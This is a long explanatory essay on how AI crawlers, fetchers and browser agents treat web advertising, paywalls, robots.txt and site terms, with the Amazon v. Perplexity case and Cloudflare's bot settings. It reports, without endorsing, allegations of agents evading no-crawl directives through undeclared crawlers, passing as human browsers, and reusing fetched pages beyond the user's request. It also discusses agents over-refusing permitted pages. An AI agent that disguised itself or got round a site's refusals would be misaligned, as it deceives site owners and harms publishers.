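# How AI Browsing Agents Should Treat Advertising, Publishers and Website Terms

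## How websites earn money and how AI agents read them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude open web pages for the people who use them. Some only download a page's text and answer a question from it. Others, called browser agents, operate a web browser for the user, clicking, typing and reading pages. Both kinds of program visit sites built for people, and many of the sites' owners earn their income from what people view, click and buy. Software that reads an article for someone may never load the advertisements. It may also open pages whose owner has asked bots to stay away, or act inside an account that the site opened for a human customer. People disagree about what such software owes the site, and the dispute depends on how a page makes money and what the publisher's server receives when a program requests the page.

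### How a page earns

Most free web pages carry advertising. When someone opens one, the server sends text, layout instructions and scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. One script contacts an advertising company, which picks an advertisement and sends it to the browser to display beside the text. Each display is called an ad impression, and advertisers pay for much online advertising by the impression. Advertisers pay for other advertisements only when a visitor clicks, whatever the visitor does afterwards. In both cases, the income depends on the script running and on the advertiser believing that a person was there to see the advertisement.

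Publishers also earn money from affiliate links to shops. Each link carries a code that identifies the publisher, and the shop pays the publisher a commission if the reader buys something. TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'*, an August 2026 news story about bot traffic, has the usual notice near the top that the site may earn a commission on purchases through its links. If an assistant passes on a product recommendation without the link, the shop never receives the code and the publisher earns nothing from the sale.

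Publishers also earn money from subscriptions, which they protect with paywalls. With a client-side paywall, the site sends the full text to the browser and covers it on the screen, usually with an invitation to subscribe. With a server-side paywall, the site withholds the text until the reader has logged in. The two can look identical to a human visitor, but a program that reads the downloaded file and doesn't run the covering script gets the whole article through a client-side paywall without doing anything to defeat it. The same program gets only a headline and perhaps a few opening lines through a server-side paywall. Some publishers accept the weaker client-side kind because it lets search engines read the full text and makes it easy to give occasional readers a few free articles.

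### How a publisher says no

The oldest method is a public text file called robots.txt, in which a site's owner lists which automated programs may open which pages. Martijn Koster, who ran a website, came up with it in 1994 after crawlers (programs that follow links from page to page and download them) overwhelmed his site, as Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. So the file was originally meant to spare servers, and crawler operators followed it by custom for more than twenty years. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) then wrote the custom down in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, published as RFC 9309, a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules.

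The file sits at a fixed address, the site's name followed by /robots.txt. A short one might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

The first line opens a group of rules for GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training material. The second line gives the path GPTBot should stay out of. Every path on a site begins with a slash, so a slash alone covers the whole site. The third line opens another group, where the asterisk stands for every program not named in any other group. Under the fourth line, those programs should stay out of any path that begins with /subscribers/ but may visit the rest of the site.

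A crawler follows the group that carries its own name and looks at the asterisk group only if there is none. If the publisher changed the second line to cover only /archive/, GPTBot could therefore open /subscribers/ too, because the fourth line never applied to it. Where an Allow line and a Disallow line both fit an address, the line with the longer path applies. Where no line fits, the crawler may open the page. A crawler may also open anything on the site if the server answers that it has no robots.txt, but it must treat the entire site as closed if the server is broken and cannot answer.

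All of this works only if the program reads the file, looks for its true name and complies. Koster and colleagues state that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and warn that listing a private path in a public file shows everyone where it is. They advise owners who want to keep visitors out to use a real security measure, such as a password. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, also describe the file as voluntary guidance, although some large publishers use it as an allowlist that permits only the bots it names.

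Robots.txt controls which pages a program opens, so it does little for an owner who objects only to how the text is used afterwards. Some sites therefore add a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of how the owner wants the content used, which does not itself block anything. Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, adds such a line to the robots.txt files of customers who let it manage them. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, give the original version as "search=yes,ai-train=no". On October 30, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began recognizing a "no AI training" signal that follows an IETF draft.

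Site terms are a website's published conditions of use, and they may forbid automated access. Visitors sometimes accept them through a specific action, such as submitting their details on TechRadar's newsletter form, which carries a notice that doing so means agreeing to its terms. More often, the terms are linked at the foot of the page and the visitor never opens them. The terms don't block anyone from visiting, though a publisher can try to enforce them in court later.

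Technical blocks are meant to stop visitors. A server can respond to a request with error 403, "Forbidden", instead of the article. It can also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Many of these refusals rely on bot detection, the methods a site uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program.

Robots.txt, preference signals and site terms are therefore requests, while a 403, a CAPTCHA, a login and a server-side paywall are barriers. OpenAI's guidance for advertisers makes the same distinction, treating robots.txt and bot-blocking services from companies such as Cloudflare or Akamai as separate layers that a crawler has to pass. The headline of *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026), about a Californian local newsroom, contrasts the sign with a block that came after it. A client-side paywall fits neither group well, because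 it is a barrier for someone looking at the screen but hardly even a request to a program that reads the file.

A site's requests and barriers can also contradict each other. An owner may forbid bots in robots.txt but block none of them, or may install a filter that blocks agents the owner would have welcomed. An agent that treats every doubtful sign as a refusal will decline to open pages it had permission to open, which is called over-refusal.

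### Four kinds of automated visitor

People often call all of these programs "AI bots", which hides the differences that matter here.

| Visitor | Who starts the visit | What the operator keeps | Does a screen show the page and its ads? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training crawler (GPTBot, ClaudeBot) | The AI company, on its own schedule | Text in a collection that trains models | No |
| Search crawler (OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot) | The search or AI company, on its own schedule | An index from which it answers later questions | No |
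| User-triggered fetcher (ChatGPT-User, Claude-User) | A user who has just asked the assistant something | Text for the answer, and often a copy for later questions | No |
| Browser agent | A user who has set a task | Whatever the task needs; products differ | Yes, on the user's own screen or a virtual one in a data center |

The rows describe purposes, and a single program can serve more than one. Google's crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search and AI training, according to Cloudflare's review of 2025. OpenAI runs a separate crawler for each purpose, but if a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use the results of one crawl for both purposes.

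Lee and Becker put the last two rows into one category, "Agent", because in both cases the program acts for a person who is often waiting for the result. This category is useful for identifying who sent the visitor but less useful for advertising, because only the browser agent draws the page. The robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, also leaves it unclear how to classify a browser agent, because it describes crawlers as automated clients and a browser as a client that displays a web page, and a browser agent is both.

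### One article, four visits

Take a regional newspaper's report on a planned tram line, free to read, with two advertisements beside the text.

When a human reader taps a link, the newspaper's server logs a request for the article from an internet address that belongs to a home or mobile provider. The request includes a user-agent string, a line of text with the browser's name and version. The browser then sends a burst of requests for photographs, fonts and scripts. The scripts fetch the two advertisements, the browser displays them, and the newspaper's audience counter, usually also a script, records a pageview.

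OpenAI's search crawler visits at another time, without a user having asked about trams. It sends its request from one of the addresses that OpenAI publishes for it. Its user-agent string begins exactly as Chrome's does on a Mac and includes the name OAI-SearchBot only near the end, with a link to an explanatory page. OpenAI adds the article's text to an index. If a ChatGPT user asks about the tram line the following week, ChatGPT can answer from that index, and the newspaper's server records nothing unless the user clicks through to the article.

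A fetcher downloads a page in response to a user's question. For example, a user asks an assistant what the tram line will cost, and the assistant downloads the article to find out. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured what a publisher can observe of this process. They set up two websites, put unguessable codes in the pages, asked AI services questions about those pages and logged every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request per question, under the names ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. The service from xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, sent a median of six, all under the names of ordinary browsers, so its user-agent string did not identify it.

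None of the services they tested could read text that appears only when a script runs. Advertisements that depend on scripts would presumably not load either, and a script-based audience counter would miss the visit, leaving the newspaper's server log as the only record. The log is an unreliable measure of readership because one entry may represent one reader or many. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page downloaded for one user to answer another's question, and that the copy could be out of date by half an hour to more than a day.

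The browser agent opens the article to find the date of the public hearing on the tram line, which its user wants in a calendar. The log looks much as it did for the human reader. The photographs and scripts load, and the advertisements do too unless something blocks them. The advertising company may count two impressions although no person looked at the page. Lee and Becker treat an advertisement as a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page. On that reading, this visit isn't what the owner intended, even though every script ran correctly.

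Where the browser runs determines what else the server can detect. Developers build browser agents by modifying ordinary browsers, as *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) explains, and the agents can reach passwords, email and financial accounts that the user keeps there. An agent running on the user's computer connects from the user's internet address. If the user subscribes to the newspaper and has logged in, the agent is logged in too. This is delegated access, which an agent exercises for a user who is personally entitled to it. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of ways to recognize browser agents, they are much harder to distinguish from people than older bots were because they use real browsers for tasks that people usually do.

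Other browser agents run on the AI company's machines. The newspaper's server then records a data center address, which few human readers have, and may also receive a cryptographic signature. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison examined a visit from ChatGPT's browser agent. It identified itself as Chrome, but its request carried extra lines that pointed to chatgpt.com and included a signature. The agent used Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signing automated requests so that a site can verify who operates the program. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can check the signatures of its current hosted browser. At launch, that browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so it would have read the free tram article and stopped at a server-side paywall.

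### How much traffic is automated

Every available count of bot traffic comes from a company that sells something to site owners worried about bots. One such company, Known Agents, offers publishers tools to monitor and control bot traffic. Deck and Tameez reported in November 2026 that the company attributed about 34% of pageviews on more than 5,000 randomly selected websites to bots over 90 days. About 29% of those bots were AI-related. If the 29% is a share of visits rather than of distinct bots, AI programs accounted for roughly one pageview in ten.

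Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with automated traffic making up more than half of what reaches the sites Cloudflare serves. The piece announces tools for controlling that traffic and charging for it. IBM's *The web's top user?* cites 57.6% from Cloudflare's public tracker and cautions that the figure may not mean what it appears to. The Cloudflare and Known Agents figures don't necessarily conflict, because the two companies monitor different sites and Cloudflare's tracker counts requests while Known Agents counts pageviews. Automated traffic also includes traffic from older programs, such as ordinary search crawlers and archivers.

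The best recent figures on browser agents come from DataDome, which sells bot protection. Search Engine Journal advises treating DataDome's numbers as one network's view. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI programs of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026. Browser agents made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. The September total is under 1% of an average month's AI traffic, though it would exclude any agent that passed for a person. Meta's Muse made a third of the September requests in the nine days after it became fully available.

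### Three views of what an agent owes

People hold roughly three views on how these agents should behave. The first is that an agent should have the same access as its user, because the user could have opened the same page by hand. The second is that the site's owner decides whether programs may enter, and that a person's permission to read a page does not extend to their software. The third is that agents may enter if they identify themselves and follow the site's conditions, and in some cases if their operators pay.

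## The view that an agent should have the same access as its user

Supporters of this view argue that if a site lets someone read an article or shop from an account, that person may choose the software they do it with, so the site should treat an AI agent much as it treats a browser. These supporters include an AI company defending its own product, civil-liberties lawyers, a browser engineer and a group of academics. They disagree about whether an agent has to identify itself as one.

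### How its holders put the case

Perplexity runs an AI search service and makes Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused the company of disguising its programs to visit sites that had refused them. Perplexity's main defense, in *Agents or Bots?* (2025), was that its assistant opens a page only when a user asks something. The company compared this to a human assistant looking something up for an employer. It added that Google's user-triggered fetchers put the user's request ahead of robots.txt, and that Cloudflare had mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests from an unrelated browser service for Perplexity's.

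Three months later, Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep Comet's assistant out of its store, where the assistant could shop from a user's own account. Amazon then sued. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying". Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of caring more about showing ads and upselling than about its customers. According to the news report *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*, the post rests on the principle that an agent acting at a user's direction automatically has the "same permissions" as that user.

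Several nonprofits supported Perplexity in friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed one with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organizations. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant that works inside that browser, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The assistant reads the page the browser displays and, when it needs to know what to do next, sends information about the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. EFF concluded that Amazon's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. In August 2026 a federal appeals court agreed and lifted an order against Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University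 called the decision "a win for user control".

The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) were mainly worried about journalism. Their joint *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that automated research tools mostly do what a person could do by hand, only faster. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gives examples. Reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, wrote a program that simulated an Amazon shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's price ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers used browser automation to write to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests. Amazon and Airbnb would have had little reason to permit either project.

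The position in these briefs is narrower than Perplexity's. The briefs oppose using an anti-hacking law against the maker of a tool, but a site that can't sue under that law may still try to block the tool.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, written by a former Mozilla browser engineer, gives a more general reason for siding with the user. Site owners tend to think a browser should faithfully display whatever they send, but users want it to work for them, and web standards have long called the browser a "user agent". Users can already enlarge a page's text, translate the page or block trackers without asking anyone. On this view, an agent that skips Amazon's sponsored products and ranks the rest by what its user wants is another browser feature of that kind.

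### Three principles for delegated access

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of this view. Five of the six authors work at universities, and the sixth, Matthew Boulos, works at Imbue AI, an AI company in San Francisco. They write from the standpoint of consumers and say they are not trying to balance every relevant consideration.

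Supporters of this view first argue that rules written for older bots don't fit agents. Most of those bots did things for private profit that no human user could do alone, such as harvesting a competitor's prices. Developers can limit an agent to tasks its user is able and entitled to do. Such an agent could compare prices, dispute unfair charges or manage subscriptions, which is help that mostly only wealthy people can buy today.

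Their principle of delegation is that a user entitled to some content or service should be able to use it through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user already has an entitlement, such as a subscription.
2. A delegate who acts for someone exercises that person's entitlement and needs none of their own. In medicine, for example, a surrogate who decides for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority.
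3. So a site that blocks the delegate is blocking the user.
4. Sites may stop users from delegating to other people, because the other person may get a benefit they would otherwise have had to pay for. An agent gets no such benefit and was never a potential customer.
5. The agent is therefore closer to a tool, like a browser. A site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a person uses, and the same neutrality should cover agents.

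The presumption protects an agent only while it stays within what its user authorized and the limits that bind the user. An agent that also gathered training data for its developer would exceed that authorization.

Sites should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why, because a user can't sensibly choose an agent or a subscription if the site secretly degrades the agent's access. Agents, in turn, should identify themselves and the people who authorized them. Otherwise a site can't tell a subscriber's agent from a scraper (a program that copies pages in bulk) using the same login.

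Under proportional restriction, a site may turn an agent away only if it has evidence of a concrete risk, either from incidents or from safety tests that show how the harm could happen. The restriction must also meet three conditions taken from legal doctrine. It must be rationally connected to its aim, meaning that it would help achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less restrictive would achieve the same aim. And it must not do more harm than good.

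Suppose agents are overloading the regional newspaper's server. Blocking all of them would reduce the load, so a ban passes the test of rational connection. It probably fails the test of necessity, because a limit on requests per minute would work too. Even with that limit, the newspaper still has to weigh the relief to its server against the delay to readers who use agents.

Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety, other people's privacy and unlawful conduct as possible grounds for restricting agents. They also allow for restrictions in places meant for people, such as support groups, but want the site to justify each case. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban fully compatible with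 their principles, because enough such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review pages. They are much less sympathetic to a site that restricts agents to lock in its users' data or protect its own agent from competition.

They acknowledge that none of this is current American law, since companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. They want legislatures to act, starting with disclosure. Until then, they suggest, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could pursue companies that advertise unrestricted access while quietly blocking agents.

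### Whether an agent takes a benefit of its own

The argument depends most on the fourth step, which explains why a site may forbid subscribers to share a password with a friend but may not forbid them to use an agent. The step is plainly true of the software, since software doesn't buy subscriptions, but it is less clearly true of the company that runs the software.

A subscriber might ask an assistant to summarize an article behind the newspaper's paywall. If the vendor uses the text for that answer and then deletes it, its position is much like a browser maker's. It may earn money from the subscriber, but the newspaper hasn't lost a sale. If the vendor keeps the text and uses it to answer a question from someone who never subscribed, it does what the password rule is meant to prevent, and could do so for many more people than one friend.

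Chen and colleagues found that vendors do reuse pages in this way, although the researchers tested their own websites and not subscribers' pages. Their finding is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's statement in 2025 that "all other agentic AI platforms" use a page immediately and don't store it in large databases for future use. Perplexity told the appeals court that Comet may send a screenshot or a copy of the page's code to its servers. According to PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising industry, Perplexity said that it uses these only to complete the task and to find software errors, and deletes them within 30 days. If so, Comet stores pages without reusing them for other people, and the premise still holds for Comet.

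Pattison and colleagues could answer that reuse exceeds the agent's delegated scope, just as collecting training data does. That seems right, but it makes the right of access depend on what happens inside the vendor's data center, which the newspaper can't observe.

Another difficulty for the claim that an agent was never a potential customer is that the paper itself describes a growing market in which AI companies pay publishers for pages they use to answer users' questions. A vendor that reaches those pages through its users' subscriptions may be avoiding a fee. A possible reply is that the vendor owes a fee only if it needed the publisher's permission, which is the point in dispute.

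Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant doesn't support giving an agent the same access as its user. Pattison and colleagues concede that a site may refuse a subscriber's human delegate, so if the comparison holds, the site could refuse an AI assistant too. Their argument is stronger if the agent is a tool, which is also how the appeals court described Comet's assistant, according to EFF.

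The argument also depends on a subscriber having bought the right to read the article by any means they like, but a publisher may think it sold a narrower right. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, told the appeals court that users cannot "pass along" their access to password-protected pages where the owner has expressly forbidden it.

### The comparison with ad blockers

Many people already read the web without ads. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law lets users decide how their software displays a page, including whether it shows the ads. They argue that an agent that reads an article for someone has the same effect on ad income as an ad blocker. They therefore suggest that protecting the income from one kind of advertising "may also turn out to be" an illegitimate ground for a site to ban agents.

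The ACLU uses the same comparison as a warning, arguing in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that Amazon's legal theory against Comet would also apply to ad blockers, translation tools and the screen readers that people with low vision use.

German courts have considered the legality of ad blockers many times, mostly because Axel Springer, a large publisher, has spent years suing Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. The IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) explains that the software stops the browser from requesting anything on a list of known advertising addresses, and hides advertisements that have already arrived by changing the browser's internal model of the page.

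By 2016 Eyeo had won a string of cases over whether people may use ad blockers. *Major Ad-Blocker Suffers Defeat Over Business Model* (Meyer, 2016) reports that Eyeo partly lost a case that June, but over its business model. Springer's attempt to have ad blockers banned under competition law finally failed in 2018, according to heise online's *Copyright*. The publisher then argued under copyright law that its web pages are computer programs and that Adblock Plus alters them without permission. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim, and in August 2023 the regional appeal court there also ruled for Eyeo, reasoning that the blocker affects how the program runs in the browser but does not change the program itself.

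The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, set that judgment aside in *Werbeblocker IV* on July 31, 2025. It found the Hamburg reasoning unclear because the appeal judges had never identified which code they were treating as protected, and had written both that the blocker leaves the program alone and that it overwrites some of the program's commands. The court sent the case back to Hamburg without ruling that ad blockers infringe copyright. According to The IPKat, if the judges there do find an infringement, they will have to consider several defenses, including whether a publisher that puts a page on the open web has consented to the copying needed to display it, even with an ad blocker running. That defense might be weaker for an agent that the publisher has refused by name in robots.txt.

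The rulings therefore support the comparison only in part. Slides published by the Gesellschaft für Informatik, a German computing society, summarize the court's competition ruling as holding that a publisher has no right to make users look at advertisements if it takes no technical measures against ad blockers. So the court let readers block ads on the understanding that publishers could lock those readers out, as some do. The equivalent rule for agents would let people use them and let sites refuse them. Pattison and colleagues want to restrict sites' ability to refuse agents, and the ad-blocking cases don't support that restriction.

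The Bundesgerichtshof added a further limit in 2019. It held that if an ad blocker's provider had a dominant market position, a court would have to balance all the interests involved and might find the blocker unlawful. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the case depended partly on whether websites had any other commercially viable way to reach the blocker's users. The same question could arise if much of the public read the news through one assistant.

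Agents also differ from ad blockers in ways that matter to publishers. Someone who visits a newspaper's page with an ad blocker still sees its name, its other headlines and its invitation to subscribe, and the newspaper can ask them to turn the blocker off. Someone who reads an agent's summary sees none of this. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote of Amazon that targeted advertising stops working when no person sees the products. A browser agent can also leave the advertiser worse off than a blocker would, by causing it to be charged for an ad that nobody saw.

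Unlike an ad blocker, an agent can also give a company page-by-page control over what the user sees. It usually sends the page to its vendor's servers, where a model determines what the agent does next and what it tells the user. Educated Guesswork, though sympathetic to users, acknowledges that a vendor can update the browser remotely and could make it carry out commands that no user had asked for. Traffic from the user's computer therefore doesn't prove that the user is directing it. The author doesn't accuse Perplexity of issuing such commands, and points out that a vendor could instead ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's machine. Such an agent would be much closer to an ad blocker.

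Another objection is that agents may generate more traffic than people. A person with an ad blocker opens one page at a time, but platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. Pattison and colleagues reply that training crawlers still account for most of the load from AI programs, and that their principles allow a site to limit agents when they impose real costs on it.

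They are less clear about whether lost advertising income is a cost of that kind. They find the complaint "rather hollow" from large platforms that have been accused of showing publishers' work without paying for it. They expect licensing deals and small automatic payments by agents to replace some of the money. If ad income collapses before those arrive, they say, the principle of proportional restriction would permit "cost-based restrictions when platform needs are at stake". But if lost ad income can justify a restriction in that case, it can't be ruled out as a ground in general. A site would instead have to show how badly it was being hurt, which a regional newspaper could probably do more easily than Amazon.

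### Whether an agent must announce itself

Amazon complained in part that Comet's assistant looked like a human shopper because Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome. Perplexity answered that it has no legal duty to use any particular string, and that Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera send substantially the same one. PPC Land reports that Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it and force customers to look at advertisements. Educated Guesswork largely sides with Perplexity. Sites have long disabled features for browsers they don't recognize, so makers of new browsers copy the names of established ones. Vivaldi mostly presents itself as Chrome for this reason.

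Pattison and colleagues disagree. They argue that a site can't be expected to honor delegated access it can't recognize, so an agent that hides what it is gives up its claim to be let in. Agents can also identify themselves in practice, as OpenAI's hosted browser agent already does by signing its requests.

The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because each assumes different rules. Under the rules Pattison and colleagues propose, a site must admit an agent that identifies itself unless the site can show a concrete risk. No such rule exists now, so a site can refuse every agent that identifies itself, and a developer whose agent does so may get its users shut out. That is a fair reason to want the duty to identify and the limit on blocking adopted together. It is a weaker reason for an agent to pass as a person in the meantime, since a site that discovers the disguise has more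 cause to distrust every agent, including those that identify themselves.

The transparency principle, which requires an agent to name the person it acts for, also conflicts with equal access when the user could read anonymously. Anyone can open the newspaper's free article without giving a name, and EFF points out that Amazon suggests signing out before browsing in its own privacy notice. If an agent should have the same access as its user, it should be able to read anonymously too. Pattison and colleagues note the conflict and suggest that in such cases an agent should, by default, show that someone has authorized it without revealing who.

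Such a proof would protect the reader's name, but somebody has to issue it and sites have to trust the issuer. A reader who uses a well-known company's agent would hardly notice the requirement. Someone running open-source software on their own computer might have no accepted issuer, and would then have less access through the agent than through an ordinary browser. In 2025, Perplexity warned of a similar "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether the companies that filter web traffic have approved a reader's tools.

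## The view that the site decides whether agents may enter

People who hold the second view argue that a site's owner may choose whom to serve because the owner pays for the server and the content. In November 2025, while trying to get Perplexity's assistant out of its store, Amazon said that outside shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" on whether to take part, according to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers*. Amazon was asking agents to identify themselves and to leave if a site refuses them.

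### The owner's case

A site pays to send every page an agent opens. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, points out that AI crawlers can cost a site money without bringing the advertising income that human visitors bring. For decades, site owners accepted the cost of search crawlers because search engines sent them readers. Cloudflare called that exchange "broken" in a 2025 press release, because AI companies now use the pages they copy to answer questions without sending visitors to the original sites.

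A shop loses less than a newspaper does, since the agent may still buy something. Fast Company Middle East's *The internet of agents is rising fast* describes an imaginary bookstore with cheap impulse buys near the checkout, coffee for sale and displays arranged with publishers. A robot sent to buy books for someone presumably pays for them, but it has no use for the coffee or the displays.

The site owner also carries much of the risk. If an agent orders the wrong size or books the wrong night, the customer complains to the shop or the hotel. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare has listed 14 problems with AI agents and argues that nearly all of them fall on websites. One reason is that site owners can see the agent but never the person behind it.

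Site owners conclude that inviting human readers doesn't mean inviting their software, just as a museum with free entry can still forbid tripods. A newspaper that puts an article on the open web offers it to people who might notice an advertisement, subscribe or return, and it can refuse a program that will do none of these things.

Everyone uses a program to open a web page, so an owner who bars agents is choosing among programs, which weakens this argument. Unlike a museum, which keeps its paintings on its own walls, a website sends a copy of the page to the reader's computer, and it is harder to see why the owner should control what happens there. The owner therefore has the strongest claim to control how many requests the server answers and what an agent does inside an account, such as placing an order or moving money. The owner has a weaker claim to decide whether a reader looks at the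 page or has software summarize it.

People who hold this view also disagree about what an agent should do when a site's owner has not said whether it may enter. Amazon's statement only requires an agent to leave when a site refuses it. A stricter version requires agents to stay out until a site invites them. The robots.txt standard fits Amazon's position, since it lets a crawler open any page that no rule covers. The stricter version became more common in 2026, partly because more publishers now name the few bots they admit, and partly because of the settings Cloudflare chooses for its customers.

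### Cloudflare's three classes

On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare introduced separate controls for Search crawlers, Training crawlers and Agent bots. Lee and Becker put both user-triggered fetchers and browser agents in the Agent class.

An owner could allow each class of bots, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. Cloudflare finds those pages automatically, according to the company's *Block AI Bots*.

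Cloudflare planned that, from September 15, new sites would by default block Agent and Training bots on pages with ads and allow Search bots on all pages. Lee and Becker reasoned that an owner puts an ad on a page for a person to see, so on those pages "we treat human attention as the end goal". They allowed Search bots because search is the most likely of the three to send visitors back.

Mixed-purpose crawlers were a problem for the plan. Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot collect pages for both search and training, and Cloudflare intended to apply to each crawler the strictest rule for any of its purposes. A new site with default settings would then have blocked Googlebot from its pages with ads, and could have lost its place in Google's results. Cloudflare wanted the operators to run a separate crawler for each purpose. Willison agreed that the combined crawlers were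 deeply unfair, because a site couldn't refuse training without also leaving search, and because rival AI developers had no such leverage over sites. He wondered whether Cloudflare had enough influence to change Google's policy.

Cloudflare changed its own plan first. In Cloudflare's *Say it once*, published on August 21, the company offered mixed-purpose crawlers continued access to sites that refuse training, with transparency as "the price of admission". PPC Land lists four conditions. The crawler's operator must:

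1. respect a no-training preference in robots.txt;
2. let owners opt out of AI summaries;
3. show owners which of their pages it made available for training, along with figures on their search results;
4. show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The arrangement seems to have depended partly on promises. PPC Land had noted in August that no major operator offered the page-by-page reporting in the third condition, and Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reported that Bing's support for the robots.txt opt-out was still pending on the day of the announcement.

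Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, written for online shops, gives the settings that took effect:

| Site | Search | Agent | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New, funded by ads | Allow | Block on pages with ads | Disallow AI Training |
| New, without ads | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Existing, old "Block AI bots" switch on | Allow | Block on pages with ads | Disallow AI Training |
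| Existing, old switch off | Allow | Allow | Allow |

"Disallow AI Training" blocks crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot but allows Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot in for search. The plain "Block" setting for training still blocks all of them, including Googlebot. Owners who had already set the three classes kept their choices, except that "Block" for training became "Disallow AI Training".

So the large search companies kept their access, while agents remained blocked on the ad pages of ad-funded sites. This is probably due more to the search companies' bargaining power than to any difference in the harm their visits do. A site can't easily do without Google, but few sites yet depend on customers who arrive through an agent.

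The third row of the table matters because the old switch was mainly for blocking training crawlers. An owner who turned it on in 2025 to do that now also blocks readers' agents from pages with ads, perhaps without having thought about agents. In such cases, Cloudflare is effectively deciding whether agents may enter.

Suppose the regional newspaper with the article on the tram line joins Cloudflare as an ad-funded site. ChatGPT's search crawler may still index the article, so ChatGPT can answer questions about the tram from the indexed copy. If a reader asks ChatGPT to open the article, Cloudflare blocks the fetcher. Either way, the newspaper earns no ad income unless the reader clicks through to its site. Ad income therefore justifies treating Search and Agent differently only if search crawling leads people to visit the site.

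Advertisements are also a rough guide to what a site's owner wants. A shop might carry a banner ad and still be glad to sell to agents, while a support group with no ads might want only human visitors. Cloudflare now asks new customers whether ads fund their site, which is better than guessing from the page, but asking whether they want agents would be more relevant.

Cloudflare sells bot controls, so it gains when site owners see agents as traffic they need to manage. The three basic settings come with every plan, including the free one, but customers pay for the more detailed tools. But Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* also promotes tools that help agents identify themselves, read pages efficiently and pay merchants. The company's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its claims about how much harm agents do, though it doesn't make its reasoning about ads wrong.

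Later changes let site owners set a separate rule for each of the most-used personal agents, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*. Sites that use Cloudflare's account-protection tool can also see which recognized assistant is logging in to which account, and can act against that account without blocking the assistant for everyone else. An assistant that Cloudflare doesn't recognize looks like ordinary traffic in that tool.

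### Publishers that admit only the bots they name

Many publishers now use robots.txt as an allowlist. The asterisk group blocks bots from the whole site and separate groups allow named crawlers, so a new bot has no permission until the publisher adds it. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now do this. The Atlantic and Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes The Wall Street Journal, also use allowlists. People Inc., a large magazine publisher, uses hard blocks, which stop a bot whether or not it reads the file.

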